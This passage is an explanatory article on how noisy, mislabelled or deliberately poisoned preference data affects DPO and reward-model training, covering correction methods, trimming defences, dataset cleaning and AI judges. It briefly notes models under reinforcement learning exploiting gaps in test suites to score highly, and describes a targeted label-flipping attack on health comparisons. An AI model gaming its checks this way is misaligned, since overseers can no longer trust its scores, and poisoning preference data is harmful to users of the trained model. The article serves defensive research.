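If p is 88% and e is 20%, the observed rate is 73%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A still scores higher, but its lead falls from about 2 to about 1. Someone who clicks at random is wrong half the time, so a developer would get a 20% error rate if 40% of the labels came from random clicks.

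DPO has the same problem. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that ordinary DPO fits the gap to the observed rate, whatever the true rate is. With a drift penalty (β) of 0.5, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the model giving A rather than B by about 55, compared with about 7 for a gap of 1.

Random labelling errors shrink the reward gap most for strong preferences. With 20% of labels reversed, a unanimous preference looks like 80%, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.6 to 1.35, while the gap for a 60% preference falls only from 0.41 to 0.24. The errors therefore make it harder for a model to distinguish an answer that nearly everyone rejects from one that most people mildly dislike.

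*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured how bad labels affect reward models by making some of their training labels random. It tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. The average score was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. With all labels random, it was 0.532, close to guessing. Accuracy fell more on difficult chat questions than on safety questions. With half the labels random, the model got 88% of the safety comparisons right and 64% of the difficult chat ones.

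Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, reversed labels in HH-RLHF and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model using DPO. Its accuracy on test comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, when 20% of the labels were reversed, but it fell to 57.0% when 40% were reversed.

The drop in performance was larger when they evaluated the answers a model wrote. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model's probabilities. Reversing 20% of the labels cut the model's win rate from 32.1% to 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a reference model. The formula may explain the larger drop, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the trained model's behaviour also depends on by how much. However, the two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison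 is only suggestive.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can adjust the DPO loss. Label smoothing gives some weight to the possibility that each label is the wrong way round:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × loss for the recorded label + e × loss for the reversed label

With e at 20%, training pushes the model towards 80% confidence in each label instead of 100%. This stops a single label from making the model very confident. But smoothing also shrinks the gaps further, as if the data contained a second layer of errors. In the example above, it lowers the observed 73% to 64%, and the gap falls from 1 to 0.56.

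Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

If the errors are random, this equals, on average, the loss that the true labels would have given. It amounts to solving the noise formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

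That turns the observed 73% back into 88%.

The correction increases the effect of every label, right or wrong, without identifying the wrong ones. It relies on right labels outnumbering wrong ones. Training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

In their clearest test, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 comparisons, then used the set to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews.

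| Training method | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% wrong, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% wrong, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% wrong, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The researchers knew the artificial error rate exactly because they had added the errors themselves, but for HH-RLHF they assumed a rate of 10%. On that dataset, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one with artificial errors.

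A wrong guess about e can do harm, and it is safer to guess too low than too high. If e is actually 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the gap in the example recovers to 1.3 instead of 2. If the developer assumes 25%, it overshoots to 3.1. At 30%, the formula gives an impossible true preference rate of 107%, and training pushes the two scores apart without limit.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values for the noise rate and keeping the one that works best on held-out comparisons. Published estimates give only a rough starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%.

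Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Suppose 73% of people honestly prefer A and 27% honestly prefer B, and a developer treats the 27% as noise. The corrected loss then trains the model as if 100% of people preferred A, so the model no longer reflects the minority's preference.

Training methods designed to tolerate bad labels can also perform worse than ordinary DPO when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found this in a test with Llama 3 8B, though the paper's own method performed best as the noise increased.

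### When errors are not spread evenly

Even honest mistakes are more common on some comparisons than others. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose they get 5% of easy comparisons and 35% of hard ones wrong, for an average of 20%. If the true preference is 88% in both cases, correcting every label with e set to 20% still ranks the right answer first, but it makes the model far too confident about the easy comparisons and gives a reward gap of 0.8 instead of 2 on the hard ones.

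Concentrated errors, like those in the medicine example, can make the correction favour the wrong answer more strongly than ordinary DPO does. Suppose a quarter of a dataset concerns health, every honest label there favours the accurate answer, and an attacker flips 80% of those labels. Now 20% of all labels in the dataset are wrong. The accurate health answers win only 20% of their comparisons, and ordinary DPO would score the inaccurate ones 1.39 points higher. The corrected loss, given the true overall error rate, turns that 20% into 0%, which pushes the model towards complete certainty in the inaccurate answers.

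Yang and colleagues developed the trimming defence, which deletes the comparisons that most influence training. They tested several methods on 160,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit, flipping 30% of the labels in three patterns. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained on clean labels, so lower is better. The "extra penalty" grows as the model's parameters move away from their starting values.

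| Method | No errors | Random flips | Flips of the most influential labels | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The corrected loss removed three-quarters of the damage from randomly flipped labels. Under the targeted attack, the model ended up almost four times as far from the clean model with this loss as it did with no defence, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate.

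Trimming worked best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that trimming deletes. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the false labels were among those comparisons, and trimming alone did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Adding the extra penalty helped there, but with clean labels the penalty hurt performance more than random flips hurt ordinary DPO. These tests used a model with only 384 trainable parameters. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% attack as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. When they flipped only 5% of the labels in smaller samples from three datasets, every version with the extra penalty did worse than ordinary DPO.

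A similar failure can occur without an attacker. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels by answer length, creating a false preference for shorter answers. A careless annotator who always picks the shorter answer would produce similar errors. They tested Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to comparisons that are hard for the model to fit. With 40% of labels flipped at random, it was right on 58.8% of test comparisons, slightly better than ordinary DPO's 57.0%. With 40% flipped by length, it was right on only 44.9%, which is worse than guessing and below ordinary DPO's 52.0%. Wrong labels that follow a simple rule can be easier for a model to fit than the right ones, and Dr. DPO then gives the wrong labels more weight.

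Cho and colleagues' own method makes small changes to the model and gives less weight to comparisons whose scores change most. It did better than Dr. DPO on the length-based errors, but at a 40% error rate it only equalled ordinary DPO. It also identifies false labels imprecisely. In a test where 20% of all labels were false, only 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of comparisons were false.

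### Guarantees when anything could be wrong

Some theorists assume nothing about the pattern of errors and limit only their number. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker inspect the dataset and change up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the answers as well as the labels. After filtering out comparisons with extreme features, their basic method works like this:

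1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε that it fits best and set the rest aside.
3. Fit the reward model again to those it kept, then choose again from the full set.
4. Stop when the fit no longer improves, and use the reward model to train with a form of reinforcement learning that also tolerates corrupted data.

If the dataset has gaps, the method also works out a range of plausible reward models and looks for behaviour that does well under the least favourable one. This discourages the model from relying on high scores that the data can't support.

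The guarantee limits how much worse the result can be than the best possible behaviour. If the comparisons are informative about everything the model might do, this limit shrinks almost in proportion to the corruption level ε, so reducing ε from 4% to 1% cuts the limit by about three-quarters. With weaker assumptions about the data, the limit depends on the square root or the fourth root of ε, and the same reduction cuts it by only half for the square root and about 30% for the fourth root.

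The proofs assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, and the limits grow quickly with the number of features. The proofs are more useful for showing what kind of data helps than for predicting how a large language model would behave. *RLHFPoison* found that discarding data that fits badly worked less well in practice.

Some damage is unavoidable. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that when learning from recorded numerical rewards instead of preferences, the worst-case loss of any method grows at least in proportion to the corrupted share of the data. They also proved that no method can adapt to an unknown corrupted share if the data does not cover everything.

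Trimming has the same weakness, since its guarantee holds only if the developer sets a high enough cap on the number of flips. In a test with a 20% attack, Yang and colleagues chose the cap that brought the model closest to one trained on clean labels, a comparison a real team could not make. Even then, only 15 of their 36 choices were high enough for the guarantee to apply.

### Cleaning a dataset with other models

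Another approach is to repair the labels before training. Some teams delete comparisons whose labels conflict with the output of a reward model or language model, and others reverse the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest example, in which the Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

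The work had two stages. In the first, which covered about one million pairs, people carefully checked some of the labels, and language models labelled other pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and sent more pairs like them for labelling. They repeated this eight times.

The second stage was automatic. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model only on the human-checked labels. One of their filters kept a pair if its existing label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model so far. About five million pairs passed without needing a new label.

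The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers then reversed the labels on rejected pairs and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6. This suggests that many of the rejected labels had been the wrong way round, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

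In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a first-round experiment, cleaning by language models alone added only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points compared with language models working alone.

The quality of the human checking mattered too. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, as they do in most crowd work, their checks improved the score by 0.4 points. Written guidance for each pair raised the gain to 1.1. The full procedure, in which annotators also had to look up facts and have code run, raised it to 3.2. A small team that pays the same kind of crowd to label everything a second time is therefore unlikely to see much improvement. Annotators could consult chatbots but had to make the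 final decision themselves, so even the gold labels were not purely human.

The second stage carries a risk for minority views. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer a brief answer, 27 prefer a detailed one, and the gold model favours the brief answer. The filter would reject all 27 minority labels, leaving a vote of 73 to 0, or 100 to 0 if the developer reverses the rejected labels and puts them back. A reward model trained on the original data would score the brief answer 1 point higher, but the cleaned data would put no limit on the gap.

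Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal this loss, because most test items record one answer as better, and a model that has learned only the majority's view can score very well on them. Liu and colleagues had language models note how controversial and subjective each pair was. A team could use such notes to exempt contested pairs from cleaning, or to keep the original split of votes.

### How well AI judges match people

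Liu and colleagues compared several AI judges on two kinds of test. One measures how often a judge picks the same answer as people do. The other, JudgeBench, uses difficult questions where one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Agreement with people's choices | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| o3-mini, highest reasoning effort | – | 86.2% |
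| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 77.3% | 80.0% |

The two chatbots matched people's choices about as often as two honest people match each other, which is 60–80% of the time. A judge could do better than this. If two people agree 73% of the time and the majority is the same size on every comparison, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single person's label 84% of the time.

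These general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. On questions with correct answers, o3-mini already did far better than GPT-4o because it reasons before answering. At its highest setting, it got every coding comparison right, and about 90% of both the reasoning and mathematics ones. It scored only 67.5% on knowledge questions, where extra reasoning can't supply facts the model hasn't learned.

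There is less evidence on expert labels. GPT-4 matched the expert's labels on the medical abstracts described earlier almost as often as a computer scientist did, but that task involved sorting abstracts into fixed categories, which are easier to define than what makes one piece of medical advice better than another.

An AI judge can also agree with people at the right rate and still judge differently. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and checked whether the group's level of agreement changed. They found that it stayed about the same for film ratings, but could not show this for political fact-checks. Film ratings may be an easy test, because people's tastes vary so much that one more opinion hardly stands out. The method also measures only how much a group agrees, so a model could pass and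 still favour certain films.

### The biases of AI judges

An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and methods such as the corrected loss handle clustered errors of this kind worst.

Style is one common source of them. RM-Bench tests whether reward models pick the correct answer when the wrong one has a more elaborate style. Skywork's previous 27-billion-parameter model was right 88.9% of the time when style favoured the correct answer, but only 42.1% when it favoured the wrong one. Training on the cleaned data reduced this problem, and the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5% in the same two cases. A team that used the older model as a judge would have trained its own model to favour presentation over accuracy.

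The order of the answers may also affect judges' verdicts. Liu and colleagues randomised the order, and they combined the verdicts of several language models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. Neither step helps when the unwanted trait is in the answers, as with the sycophancy that the Olmo 3 preference set encouraged.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need neither an annotator nor a judge model. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in coding it can run the model's code against a set of tests. The result becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. A program can also check whether the model followed a simple instruction, such as to answer in fewer than 200 words.

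Scoring outputs with a fixed rule removes most of the problems in the earlier sections. Nobody can click carelessly or rent out an account, and there is no disagreement because the rule gives the same result every time. But the reward is only as good as the rule. If the answer key contains a mistake, training consistently rewards that mistake. If the tests miss a case, a program that fails on it still gets full marks, and reinforcement learning tends to find such gaps because exploiting them is an easy way to score highly.

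Liu and colleagues note that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. A program can check whether a proof is correct, for example, but not whether a student would find the explanation clear or whether a letter of condolence is kind. To judge such qualities, developers have to ask people or use a model that learned from people.

Human labels are most valuable when the goal is to measure people's opinions, such as what a community finds offensive or how people think a chatbot should handle a political dispute. An AI judge can only estimate those opinions from its training. Teams also need people to label specialist subjects where the judge lacks knowledge, and to produce the trusted labels used to check the judge. A small team can usually do without human labels for routine coding and mathematics, and for comparisons where one answer is plainly worse.

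### Whom a small team ends up trusting

A team that uses AI feedback needs to know what the judge model learned and from whom, rather than whether human annotators were careful. The judge's maker chose its training data and decided how it should behave on sensitive subjects. If the maker tuned the judge to avoid controversy, it may mark down frank answers, and the team's model will learn to avoid controversy too. When the judge is a hosted service, the maker can also change it between batches of labels. Downloading an open-weight judge prevents such changes but does not reveal the labels used to train it.

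Someone who downloads a ready-made reward model such as Skywork-Reward-V2 also relies on the annotators behind dozens of public datasets, the language models that labelled and filtered the pairs, and the people who checked the gold labels. A fault in a popular model can also spread widely. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 top-ranked models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. Someone who checks one of these models against another could therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation.

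A small team can still test a judge on the subjects that matter most to it. If a knowledgeable person labels 100 clear-cut comparisons on one subject, a judge that is right 90% of the time will usually score between 84% and 96%. At four minutes per comparison, the labelling takes less than seven hours. The test would reveal that a judge is often wrong about a particular medicine only if the team included questions about that medicine.
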